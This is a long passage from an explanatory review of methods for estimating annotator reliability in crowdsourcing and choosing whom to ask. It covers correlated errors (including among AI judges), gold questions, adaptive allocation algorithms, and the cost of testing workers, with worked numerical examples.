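On two other tasks, triangular estimation and EM both stayed within 2 percentage points of the majority vote. Triangular estimation did best where workers had long records, and did very badly on the sentence task. Paun and colleagues' unpooled and hierarchical models were wrong on only 8% and 7% of the same sentence pairs, so it is possible to learn people's error rates from sparse data, but it is risky to rely on a few pairwise agreement rates without a prior.

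### When people make the same mistakes

All of these methods assume that people err independently, an assumption that fails when some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and on the other half everyone is wrong 40% of the time. Each person's true error rate is 20%. Two people agree on every easy question and on 52% of the hard ones, so they agree on 76% overall. From this agreement rate, the three-person formula gives an error rate of 14%, and having people answer more questions would not correct this estimate.

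The size of the mistake follows a simple rule. Take three people with the same error rate p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The formula then returns an apparent error rate p′ that satisfies

p′(1 − p′) = (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p).

When error rates are low, the apparent rate is roughly 1 − ρ times the true rate. In the example with hard questions, the correlation ρ is 0.25, so the formula misses somewhat more than a quarter of people's mistakes.

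Copying does more damage, because it can also reverse the ranking. Suppose Ann and Ben copy all their answers from the same AI model, which is wrong 20% of the time. Cara works alone and is wrong 10% of the time. Ann and Ben always agree with each other, and each agrees with Cara on 74% of questions. The formula gives:

| | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 0% |
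| Ben | 20% | 0% |
| Cara | 10% | 26% |

A weighted vote based on these estimates would ignore Cara completely, and a manager would probably dismiss her. Two workers who secretly exchange answers would have the same effect.

Annotators who use different AI models might still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If three annotators each relied on a different one of these models and were wrong 8% of the time, the agreement formula would put their error rates at only about 3%.

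Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five smaller open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier models were equivalent to 1.4. Adding judges with the same average correlation ρ can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 when ρ is 0.56. This effective number describes how precisely the judges' average error rate is known, so it doesn't directly predict how often their majority is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine AI judges and finds that established methods of combining votes couldn't make up the difference.

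The errors of people who work independently should be less correlated than this, but many annotation tools now show them a model's suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that such suggestions influenced crowd workers' answers on a deliberately ambiguous task. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) took the simple precaution of revealing the model's output only after annotators had recorded an initial judgment. That keeps the initial answers usable for estimating reliability, but it can't stop someone from consulting a chatbot in another window.

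### Correcting for shared mistakes

If hard questions cause the correlation, the model can include difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one such model, GLAD, in which a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability

1/(1 + exp(−αβ)),

where α is the person's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is near zero, everyone is close to guessing, so several mistakes on the same item no longer look like a coincidence. But each item now has its own unknown, and the system may have only a few answers from which to estimate it. Paun and colleagues found the Phrase Detectives data too sparse to fit their two models with item difficulty. On the sentence task, adding difficulty to a hierarchical model brought no improvement.

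Item difficulty also doesn't seem to explain some of the errors that models share. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the errors of the six frontier models they tested for how hard each item had been for weaker, open-weight models. On their main dataset, the average correlation among the frontier models' errors barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467.

Another option is to model the correlations directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives each pair of judges a term for how strongly their answers go together, which can differ between the two true classes. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so there can be as many as 90 extra numbers to estimate. Such a model should work best when only some people copy from one another. With a fourth, independent annotator, for example, Ann and Ben's perfect agreement would stand out, because no set of individual error rates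 could produce all six pairwise agreement rates. But if everyone shares the same bias equally, the agreement rates can be identical to those of a more accurate group.

Collecting more opinions of the same kind doesn't solve this either. Suppose five inspectors, each right 80% of the time, approve a label. If their errors are independent, the approvals multiply the odds that the label is correct by 4⁵ = 1,024. If all five share the bias that produced the label, they would have approved it whether or not it was correct, so the odds shouldn't change. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system which assumes independence can therefore become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method instead tracks correctness and shared bias together, and can request a fresh label or a final ruling when another inspection would be uninformative. In conditions where shared bias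 made inspections unreliable, this reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two separately. The method is guaranteed to choose the best action only if the system already knows how strongly each bias affects people's answers.

That knowledge has to come from outside the group, usually from gold questions. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video clips, combined gold questions with Dawid and Skene's method. It kept the gold answers fixed throughout and used each annotator's record on the gold questions as their starting confusion matrix.

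A few gold questions can be enough to correct a ranking if the designer chooses them well. Ann and Cara disagree on 26% of questions, and Cara is right on 69% of those, but the agreement formula implies that Ann is right on all of them. If an expert settled five of their disagreements, there would be a 99.7% chance that the expert sided with Cara at least once, which would show that Ann isn't perfect.

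However, settling disagreements can't reveal mistakes all three people share. Ann, Ben and Cara give the same wrong answer on 2% of questions, which is 2.7% of the questions they agree on. An expert who checked 100 of those would expect to find fewer than three mistakes. The gold questions therefore need to include some that everyone agrees on, and hundreds of these are needed to measure the shared errors precisely.

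A modest correction may work best. Hossain and colleagues trained a system to choose among four ways of combining votes, using 100 human-labelled examples from each new dataset. On each of eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, it chose a plain majority vote.

Designers also need to replace gold questions often because, as Joglekar and colleagues warn, workers discuss them and learn the answers. If the experts who write the answer key consult the same AI model as Ann and Ben, the key will contain the model's mistakes, and Ann and Ben will still look better than Cara.

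## How does a system choose whom to ask while still learning who is reliable?

A hospital that needs a verdict today can't wait until it has collected enough answers to estimate everyone's error rate. It has to choose whom to ask using the records it has so far, and each new answer changes those records. Most systems that work this way repeat a loop for every case:

1. Rank the available people, usually by estimated accuracy.
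2. Ask the first one or two and combine their answers in a weighted vote.
3. If the result is too uncertain, ask the next person. Otherwise, issue the label.
4. Update the records and move on to the next case.

The system has to explore by sending some cases to reviewers it currently ranks low. Otherwise, a good clinician who made two mistakes in her first week may never get another case. Computer scientists call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

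### An algorithm for experts with no track record

Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, designed a version of this loop for medical screening, where cases keep arriving and nobody knows in advance how good each doctor is. For each expert, the algorithm stores the number of answers, t, and the estimated number of right answers, s. Its estimate of their accuracy, called trust, is the average of a Beta distribution that starts with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one:

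trust = (s + 1)/(t + 2).

A new expert starts at 50%, and an expert with 17 right answers out of 18 has a trust of 90%.

The algorithm always asks at least two experts. It scores each possible verdict by multiplying one number per expert. That number is r, the expert's trust, if the expert chose that verdict, and (1 − r)/(K − 1) otherwise, where K is the number of possible verdicts. The algorithm picks the verdict with the largest product, and its confidence is that product divided by the sum of the products for all verdicts. For yes-or-no questions with equal starting odds, this is the same as the weighting rule from earlier.

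In one example, a case has four possible verdicts, A to D, and the confidence threshold is 90%. The first expert has a trust of 90% and answers A. The second has a trust of 80% and answers B.

| Verdict | First expert | Second expert | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.0600 | 65.9% |
| B | 0.033 | 0.8 | 0.0267 | 29.3% |
| C | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.0022 | 2.4% |
| D | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.0022 | 2.4% |

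Confidence in A is 66%, so the algorithm asks a third expert, whose trust score is 70%. If he answers A, confidence rises to 93% and the algorithm stops. If he answers B, B becomes the leading verdict at 74%, and the algorithm asks a fourth expert. If the first two experts had both answered A, confidence would have been 99% and the algorithm would have stopped there.

After each case, the algorithm runs expectation-maximisation on the full history of answers to re-estimate how reliable each expert is. Later answers can therefore change how it scores earlier ones, but it does not revise labels it has already issued.

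Bary and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the experts. The first ranks them by an upper bound on their accuracy. This bound tightens as an expert answers more questions, so cases go both to good experts and to those who have answered few. The second, greedy ranking, uses trust alone once everyone has had a first turn. The third ranks experts at random, which suits a hospital that wants to share out the work or train its students.

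They tested the algorithm on three datasets, none of which contains answers from doctors:

| Task | Who answered | Possible answers | Average accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of brain tumour in an image | 6 neural networks | 5 | 69% | 75% |
| Sentiment of tweets about the weather | 110 Mechanical Turk workers | 4 | 71% | 87% |
| Genre of a music clip | 44 Mechanical Turk workers | 10 | 73% | 70% |

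Reaching 88% accuracy on the tweets took 12 people per tweet when the number was fixed in advance, but an average of six when the algorithm could stop early, the largest saving reported. Savings were smaller when the accuracy target required either very few people or nearly everyone, because the algorithm had little room to vary the number. It asked many people at first and far fewer once it had learned how reliable each person was.

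Greedy ranking gave the best results on the tumour images, but it distributed the work unevenly. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone does the same amount of work and close to 1 when one person does nearly everything. Greedy ranking's was 0.66 at a low confidence threshold, about the same as if two of six experts had split all the work equally (0.67). Ranking by upper bound gave 0.09. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly worse result to avoid sending almost every case to the same two doctors.

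### Earlier algorithms

Ranking annotators by an upper bound is a much older idea. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2009) introduced IEThresh, which calculates an upper confidence bound on how often each annotator agrees with the majority and asks everyone whose bound is above a set fraction of the highest one. Suppose an annotator agrees with the majority on three of his first five questions. His 95% upper bound is 128%, which is impossibly high because five answers are so few, so IEThresh keeps asking him. If he is still at 60% after 50 questions, his bound has fallen to 74%. If the highest bound is 99% and the cut-off is 80% of that, or about 79%, he gets no more questions.

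On some datasets, IEThresh reached a given accuracy with less than half as many queries as asking everyone, and less than a third as many as choosing people at random. But its bound has the same flaw as the textbook interval described earlier. If an annotator agrees with the majority on all four of her first questions, her record has no spread, so her upper bound is 100%. An annotator who agrees on three out of four has an upper bound of 155%. With the cut-off above, IEThresh would drop the annotator with the perfect record and keep the other one. Wilson intervals would rank the two correctly, with upper bounds of 100% and 95%.

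CrowdSense, a later algorithm, explores at random instead. For each item, it requests votes from the two people with the best records and a third person chosen at random. It then adds the next-best person only if their vote could overturn the result or bring it close to a tie. It also shrinks accuracy estimates based on few votes towards 50%. CrowdSense is designed to predict the majority vote of the whole crowd, so it will reproduce the crowd's mistakes even if it predicts that vote perfectly.

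### Boxes, outlines and other complex answers

Exact agreement is a poor measure when people draw boxes around objects, because two careful annotators will almost never draw identical boxes. In *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a similarity score between 0 and 1, such as how much two boxes overlap. They developed the method for labelling at Meta, where a separate system chooses the annotators, so their algorithm decides only whether to ask for another label. Most items get at most three labels, so the most important decision is whether the first one is good enough.

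The method scores each person by their average similarity to others who labelled the same items. On a yes-or-no question, similarity is just agreement, so the agreement-rate formula from the previous section applies. If someone's accuracy is c and the others are right 80% of the time, it gives

0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c.

Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with the others on 74% of questions, and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. The relationship is a straight line, so a system can use it to estimate people's accuracy from how often they agree with others. Meir and colleagues fit the line using a few items that an auditor has also labelled. This takes far fewer audited items than measuring each person separately, because a line has only two unknowns. The algorithm then shrinks each estimate towards the group average, giving the person's own score a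 weight of n/(n + 10) after n comparisons with other people.

An improved version estimates accuracy separately for each kind of answer a person gives. Suppose labels A and B are equally common, and an annotator always recognises A but gets B right only half the time. She is right 75% of the time overall. Her B answers are always right, because she never mistakes an A for a B, but her A answers are right only two-thirds of the time. The system should therefore accept her Bs immediately and get a second opinion on her As.

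This version gave the best trade-off between cost and quality on all four Meta datasets. On one of them, it needed only 81% of the labels to match the comparison method's accuracy. This saving is much smaller than the best result from Bary and colleagues, but there is less to save when an item gets at most three labels.

More recent work tries to avoid collecting unnecessary answers. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a model tested on about a million answers from 94 annotators on a professional platform, who judged whether pictures showed things such as a pedestrian or a person on a bicycle. The model predicts how likely an annotator is to disagree with the eventual majority, using the annotator's record and how ambiguous the picture seems, and the system cancels the assignment if that likelihood is high. In a simulation on the recorded answers, this removed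 35% of them while leaving more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Cancelling the same number at random changed more labels.

The 99.9% figure measures agreement with the original majority, not how many labels were correct. The system would treat an annotator who is often right when the majority is wrong as not worth paying. The cuts were also uneven. At the 35% level, 19 of 87 annotators lost no work, while nine lost more than half of theirs.

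### Testing volunteers while they work

The citizen-science project Space Warps avoids relying on the majority by continually testing its volunteers. The volunteers search for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies massive enough to bend the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or multiple images. Lenses are so rare that Marshall and colleagues expected only about 100 in the 430,000 images of the project's first search (*Space Warps*, 2015).

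The website mixed training images into each volunteer's stream. Some contained a simulated lens, and others were real images in which experts had found no lens. Training images made up 40% of a volunteer's first 20 images and 10% after the first 60, and volunteers learned immediately whether they had classified each one correctly. The system used only the answers on training images to update each volunteer's confusion matrix, which estimates how often the volunteer spots a lens and how often they correctly pass over an image without one.

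After 60 images, volunteers had seen an average of nine training images of each kind. That is too few for a precise estimate, so the system adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each count. Newcomers start at 50% on both rates, so their votes have no effect until they have answered some training images.

Each survey image started with a 0.02% probability of containing a lens, and every vote moved this up or down according to the volunteer's confusion matrix. The website stopped showing an image once its probability fell below 1 in 10 million, and the team kept images above 95% as candidates. If a volunteer is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image, a "no lens" vote divides the odds by nine, so four such votes reject an image. With volunteers who are right 75% of the time, it takes seven. In practice, images typically needed about ten votes.

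This worked much better than treating everyone alike. Marshall and colleagues found that the system detected around 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When they instead assumed that every volunteer was 75% accurate, it never detected more than 80% in the first stage of the search, or 60% in a harder second stage. Both results come from training images, and the team had left out simulated lenses that were hard to see, so the detection rate for real ones may be lower. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018) applied the same method to recorded answers from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which volunteers sort galaxies by shape, and found that it cut the number of answers needed by two-thirds.

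Space Warps now searches images from the Euclid space telescope. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science*, asked 769 volunteers to grade candidates as definite, probable, possible or not a lens, which gives each volunteer a four-by-four confusion matrix. The median volunteer had only 13 answers to estimate it from, so the researchers also tried a single matrix for the whole crowd, estimated from 2,000 answers. The shared matrix worked well for images without a lens, reaching 85% confidence after four votes, but individual matrices needed far fewer votes than the shared one for definite lenses. Even very rough estimates of individual reliability can therefore be useful.

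However, the probabilities this process produces can be far too confident. A companion paper by Holloway, Verma and colleagues, *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (2026), describes a group of candidates with very high scores. If those scores were probabilities, each candidate would have less than a one in 700 million chance of not being a lens. In earlier searches, experts had judged only 50% to 85% of such candidates to be definite or probable lenses. The paper warns against reading the scores as probabilities because the training images contain simulated lenses. The scores would also be too high if volunteers were fooled by the same spiral galaxy. Designers should therefore choose a stopping threshold by checking how often labels above it are correct.

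### Judging people by a consensus they helped to form

A system without training images or an auditor has to score people against labels that came from their own answers. This can go wrong very early. Suppose Cara is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, while Ann and Ben are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If a majority vote decides the first case, there is an 8% chance that Ann and Ben are both wrong and outvote Cara, who is right. If the system then immediately scores everyone against that label, it gives Ann and Ben a trust of 67% each and Cara 33%.

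From then on, the system asks Ann and Ben first. If they agree on the second case, confidence is 80%, which meets a threshold of 80%, so the system stops and raises both their scores without asking Cara. If they disagree, the result is a tie and Cara has the deciding vote. But because the system's trust in her is 33%, it counts her "yes" as evidence for "no". It therefore gives the opposite of her answer, is wrong 90% of the time, and records another mistake for her.

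Re-estimating everyone's record from the full history, as Bary and colleagues do, can undo this damage. Once the three have answered enough of the same questions, the system can tell from their pattern of agreement that Cara is the most accurate. Revising only the labels takes less computation. *A Light-Weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that scores workers against the system's own labels in a first pass, then uses the final scores to relabel every item in a second. Across 20 datasets, this method had the second-highest average accuracy of ten and ran about a thousand times faster than the most accurate one. The second pass doesn't correct the workers' scores, though, so if Cara's score was unfairly low early on, it would recover only as she answered more questions.

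Reviewing the history also can't help if the system has stopped asking Cara, because there are no new answers of hers to compare. Ranking by upper bound helps because a short record leaves her bound high, and CrowdSense helps by choosing a third person at random. *Minority Reports* applies its safeguards to questions rather than people. Its system never cancels an answer until a question has at least three votes, and it keeps asking if 20% or more of them dissent. But if the first three annotators all make the same mistake, the system can still cancel the answer of the person who would have corrected them.

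Another safeguard is to leave a person's own vote out of the consensus used to score them. In the long run, Cara agrees with each of the others on 66% of questions, while Ann and Ben agree with each other on only 58%. Cara therefore ranks first, with an average agreement of 66% to their 62%. The average similarity score that Meir and colleagues use also leaves out the person's own vote, and the Euclid team compares each expert grader with the average grade from everyone else. This stops an expert's own grade from counting in their favor, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

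Only outside evidence, such as the training images in Space Warps, can show that someone who usually disagrees with the group is right. Auditor labels also work if the auditor checks enough of each person's answers. A few auditor labels used only to fit the line relating similarity to accuracy wouldn't help such a person.

The Euclid search had a similar problem with its neural networks, which were trained partly on lenses that earlier versions had found. Later versions could therefore have kept missing any kind of lens that the first ones missed. To address this, the team showed volunteers 50,000 objects picked at random, regardless of their network scores. Seven definite or probable lenses among them had already scored high enough to go straight to experts, and the volunteers found one more that the networks had rejected.

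## What does it cost to find out who is reliable?

Every gold question takes the place of a real one, and learning how reliable an annotator is becomes more valuable the longer she stays. Employers commonly ignore this trade-off. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, found that they typically mix in 10% to 30% gold questions for every worker, however well that worker has done so far. Three research groups collecting labels for the same kind of task had used 13%, 20% and 30% gold questions, and required a minimum accuracy of 67%, 80% and 85%. None described a method for choosing these numbers.

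### Test, use or replace

Bragg and colleagues built a controller that decides, after each answer from a worker, whether to give her a gold question, give her a real question, or dismiss her and hire someone else. They assume that every worker is either skilled or unskilled, and the controller tracks the probability that the current worker is skilled. Only her answers to gold questions provide evidence of her accuracy, because the controller can't check the others.

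The controller also needs a penalty for mistakes. A right answer to a real question earns 1 point and a wrong one loses a/(1 − a) points, where a is the accuracy that the designer requires, so a worker who exactly meets the requirement earns zero points on average. If the requirement is 85%, a mistake loses 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 points.

Suppose half of all workers are right 95% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. On real questions, the better kind earns an average of 0.67 points per answer and the worse kind loses an average of 1 point. A right answer to a gold question is 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 times as likely to come from the better kind, so it multiplies the odds that the worker is the better kind by 1.36. A wrong answer is 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as likely to come from the worse kind, so it divides those odds by 6, and it takes about six right answers to offset it.

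| Gold answers so far | Chance that she is the better kind | Expected points per real question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −0.17 |
| Two right | 65% | 0.08 |
| Ten right | 95% | 0.59 |
| Ten right, then one wrong | 78% | 0.30 |
| Ten right, one wrong, six more right | 96% | 0.59 |

After two right answers, giving her real questions is already slightly better than nothing. But if the controller stopped testing her then, there would be a 35% chance that it had kept someone who loses a point on every question, and no later test would reveal the mistake.

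### How long she stays

How much testing is worthwhile depends on N, the total number of questions the worker will answer. If the chance of wrongly keeping a worker of the worse kind is δ, the expected loss from that mistake is about δ × N points. Once this loss falls to about one point, further testing loses more points than it saves, so δ should be roughly 1/N.

Reaching that level of certainty takes surprisingly few questions. As in the sequential test described earlier, it is easiest to add up logarithms. For a worker who is right 95% of the time, each gold answer raises the log odds by an average of

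0.95 × ln(1.36) − 0.05 × ln(6) = 0.20.

Odds of N to 1 therefore take about ln(N)/0.20 gold questions. The table compares this with a fixed policy of 20% gold questions.

| Questions she will answer | Gold questions needed | Share of her answers | Gold questions under a 20% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 23% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.5% | 2,000 |

Doubling the number of questions someone answers adds only three or four gold questions. The 20% policy is about right for someone who answers 100 questions, but extremely wasteful for someone who answers 10,000.

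This calculation assumes that her accuracy never changes. In most of their simulations, Bragg and colleagues gave diligent workers a 1% chance after each question of permanently starting to guess. The controller then tested newcomers several times and afterwards included one gold question in roughly every six, adding more if a worker got one wrong. Its overall rate of testing was therefore close to common practice, but it tested more when a worker's reliability was in doubt. When workers never lapsed, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start.

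### Gains on real answers

Bragg and colleagues also tried the controller on recorded answers from Mechanical Turk workers, who had matched names in sentences to Wikipedia entries. They set the required accuracy at 85%. The records didn't show the order of each worker's answers, so the researchers shuffled them, which removed any decline over time. They therefore compared the controller mainly with a single opening test, rather than with a method that mixed gold questions in throughout the work. In the test, workers answered seven gold questions and were dismissed if they got more than one wrong.

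| Dataset | Policy | Real questions answered | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | Controller | 2,656 | 90.8% | 1,018 |
| | Opening test | 2,895 | 87.5% | 482 |
| | No testing | 3,857 | 79.8% | −1,347 |
| Rajpal | Controller | 6,867 | 87.7% | 1,215 |
| | Opening test | 7,629 | 86.8% | 903 |
| | No testing | 8,885 | 84.9% | −62 |
| LinTag | Controller | 1,253 | 79.6% | −440 |
| | Opening test | 2,842 | 78.4% | −1,251 |
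| | No testing | 3,999 | 76.3% | −2,320 |

The controller's best result was on LinWiki, where it scored 111% more points than the opening test. It collected 8% fewer answers and raised their accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. These modest differences more than doubled the score because both policies were close to the 85% accuracy at which the score is zero.

The controller achieved its gain while asking more gold questions than the opening test did. Each policy could collect 3,857 answers on LinWiki, so the controller must have used about 1,200 of them on gold questions, compared with about 960 for the opening test. As it learned, it dismissed workers more often and gave each one fewer real questions, while the number of gold questions per worker stayed the same or fell slightly. The extra gold questions went to testing replacements for the dismissed workers.

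The gain depended on how many questions inaccurate workers answered if nobody dismissed them. On LinWiki, some answered a large number, so dismissing them early prevented many mistakes. On the other two tasks, they tended to leave after a few questions anyway. LinTag also had so few workers who met the 85% requirement that no policy could produce labels of the required accuracy, and the controller limited its losses mainly by collecting fewer labels.

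A new system also has to estimate what share of the workforce is skilled, how accurate each type of worker is, and how often workers lapse or leave. Its controller starts with a conventional testing policy and gradually switches to its own as the estimates improve. In one simulation with 4,000 questions and a required accuracy of 86%, a controller that was given these numbers from the start finished with a positive score. One that had to estimate them was gaining points by the end but hadn't yet made up its early losses. A short project may therefore do better to use rough numbers from a similar project than to estimate its own.

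### When ordinary work reveals skill

In some jobs, every piece of work has a visible result. A client knows whether a program runs, so an employer can learn about a programmer without gold questions. The employer can still lose output while learning, though, if the work that reveals a person's skills isn't the work they do best.

*Matching while Learning* (Johari, Kamble and Kanoria, 2018) analyses an online labour platform where each worker does N jobs and then leaves. The platform knows the kind of each job and how well each type of worker does at it, but not a new worker's type. In the main example, programmers and designers can each do only their own kind of job, while "gurus" can do both. The table gives the probability that each type of worker succeeds at each kind of job.

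| | Programming job | Design job | Mixed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Designer | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Guru | 50% | 80% | 60% |

There aren't enough design jobs for everyone who is good at them. If the platform knew everyone's type, it would give programming jobs to the programmers and design jobs to the designers. The gurus would take the remaining design jobs and do mixed jobs the rest of the time. A guru would succeed 80% of the time on an extra design job, compared with 60% on a mixed job, so using up a design job elsewhere loses an expected 0.2 successes.

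Suppose a new worker is in fact a programmer. Programming is the best work for her, but programmers and gurus both succeed at it half the time, so no number of programming jobs would show which she is. The platform has to give her some design or mixed jobs to make sure it isn't wasting a guru on programming. Each design job loses 0.3 successes because her chance of success falls from 50% to 20%, and another 0.2 because the job is no longer available to someone better, for a total loss of 0.5.

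Each design job raises the log odds that she is a programmer rather than a guru by an average of

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83.

Reaching odds of N to 1 takes about ln(N)/0.83 design jobs, each costing 0.5 successes, so the total loss is about 0.60 × ln(N). Spread over all her jobs, this is

0.60 × ln(N)/N per job.

If she does 100 jobs, that means five or six design jobs and a loss of 2.8 successes, out of the 50 she could have expected from programming alone. If she does 1,000, it means about eight design jobs and a loss of 4.2 successes out of 500. (A mixed job costs only 0.4 successes, but it reveals less, so it is a more expensive way to learn the same amount.)

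The platform gives up much less to identify a guru. Mixed jobs are among the best work for gurus, and the results also show who is a guru, because programmers succeed at only 10% of these jobs and designers at 20%. Once the platform suspects that someone is a guru, it can confirm this with work it would have given them anyway.

Johari and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. When learning and earning conflict for at least one type of worker, every possible policy loses at least about C(log N)/N per job, where C depends on the types of workers and jobs, and their own policy achieves this bound. When there is no such conflict, C is zero and the loss is at most of order (log log N)/N. This smaller loss comes from an early phase in which the policy picks jobs at random until one worker type is about log N times as likely as any other (only about 7 times for N = 1,000).

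The policy also saves effort by tolerating harmless mistakes. If it mistakes a guru for a designer, the guru gets design jobs, which suit gurus too, so the policy accepts a probability of about 1/log N of this mistake. It accepts a probability of only about 1/N of mistaking a programmer for a guru, because the programmer would then get work she mostly fails at.

The conflict probably also arises for reviewers. If two clinicians do equally well on routine scans, a hospital that sends them only routine scans will never learn which of them can read the difficult ones.

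### Trying out many people

The cost of learning grows with the number of candidates. In *Efficient crowdsourcing of unknown experts using bounded multi-armed bandits*, Tran-Thanh, Stein and colleagues (2014) studied employers who hire freelancers on a fixed budget. Each freelancer sets a price and can work only a limited number of hours. On oDesk, a large marketplace for such work, only 85,329 of 2.5 million registered workers had completed at least an hour of work or earned at least a dollar by August 2013, so an employer would usually know very little about an applicant.

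Their method sets aside a share ε of the budget to try out all the applicants equally. It then ranks them by estimated quality per dollar and spends the remaining budget on the top-ranked person first, moving down the list as each person runs out of hours.

Suppose ten developers each charge $25 an hour, and the employer spends 20% of a $5,000 budget on a trial (ε = 20%). The trial costs $1,000 and buys four hours from each developer. If the ten are on average half as productive as the ones the employer would have chosen with perfect knowledge, the trial loses 10% of what the budget could have achieved. The employer then has only four hours of evidence about each developer and may still pick the wrong ones.

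The best ε balances these two losses. The cost of trials is proportional to ε × B. The typical error in each estimate shrinks as 1/√(ε × B) and affects nearly all the remaining spending, so picking the wrong people costs about B/√(ε × B) = √(B/ε). The total loss is smallest when ε is proportional to 1/B^(1/3), and it then grows as B^(2/3). An employer with eight times the budget should therefore spend half as large a share on trials, which is four times as much money, and would lose half as much per dollar.

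This loss grows much faster than the logarithm in Johari and colleagues' result. Their platform only has to distinguish a few known types of worker, while Tran-Thanh and colleagues' bound also covers freelancers who are almost equally good. Ranking such people correctly takes a lot of evidence, although choosing the wrong one adds little to the loss.

On data from real oDesk projects, the method typically achieved around 90% of what an employer with perfect knowledge could have achieved, and it outperformed existing methods by up to 300%. Tran-Thanh and colleagues also tried replacing the equal trials with a method that drops the worst-looking people one by one, but this didn't improve the results. Because of the limits on hours, the employer needs several good people, so finding the single best one quickly is less useful.

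### The extra cost of having no right answers

Liu and Liu (2015), in *An Online Learning Approach to Improve the Quality of Crowdsourcing*, considered a system that has to label T items without ever being given the right answers, whereas a freelancer's client can at least judge the finished work. The goal is to find the group of workers whose majority vote is most accurate, without paying for people who don't improve it.

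Their algorithm alternates between learning and using what it has learned. In the learning rounds, it gives all the workers a test question and later asks them the same question again. It treats the majority of all the votes so far as the correct answer and scores each worker by how often they agree with the majority. In the other rounds, it uses the group of workers that looks best.

The total regret is of order (log T)². A mistake in ranking the workers could affect all the remaining items, so the system has to keep the chance of one to about 1/T, which takes a number of test questions proportional to log T. With gold questions, whose answers are already known, the regret would be of order log T. Here, the system also has to work out the answer to each test question. Keeping the chance of a wrong answer key to about 1/T requires repeating each question a number of times proportional to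 log T, which brings the total to order (log T)².

The repetitions require many answers. If five workers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time in each round. By Hoeffding's inequality, 31 rounds (155 answers) are enough to bring the chance of a wrong key for a single test question below 1 in 1,000, and 61 rounds are enough for 1 in a million. If the workers are right only 60% of the time, reaching 1 in 1,000 takes 104 rounds, or 520 answers.

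These numbers also depend on workers answering independently each time, so that someone who was wrong in one round may be right in the next. Real people remember their answers and repeat their mistakes, so repeating a question reveals who is answering at random but not who is consistently wrong. If three of the five believe that an Indigo Bunting is a Blue Grosbeak, asking them 31 times won't help.

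The second logarithm can almost be avoided. The journal version, *An Online Learning Approach to Improving the Quality of Crowd-Sourcing* (2017), gives a lower bound of log T multiplied by any function that grows without limit, however slowly, and shows that a small change to the algorithm achieves it. A likely reason is that the key doesn't have to be almost certainly right. An imperfect key makes good and bad workers look more alike, as shown earlier, but the better workers still score higher if the key's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

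### Is it worth adapting at all?

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) studies a system that, unlike those described so far, can't keep its best workers, because each worker answers one batch of yes-or-no questions and never returns. The system can't choose who comes next either. An adaptive system can use the answers so far to choose the questions in the next batch, while a non-adaptive one fixes all the batches in advance.

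They measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of the workers' squared reliabilities, θ². It is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. To label all the questions with an error rate of at most ε, a system needs a number of answers per question proportional to

(1/q) × log(1/ε).

This holds for both kinds of system, so in the worst case adapting can't reduce the number of answers by more than a constant factor.

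Suppose a fixed plan collects ℓ answers to each question, and 30% of workers are always right while the rest guess, which makes q = 0.3. With probability 0.7^ℓ, all the answers to a question come from guessers, and the system can then do no better than guess, even if it knows who the guessers are. Its error rate is therefore at least ½ × 0.7^ℓ, which falls below 1% only with 11 or more answers per question.

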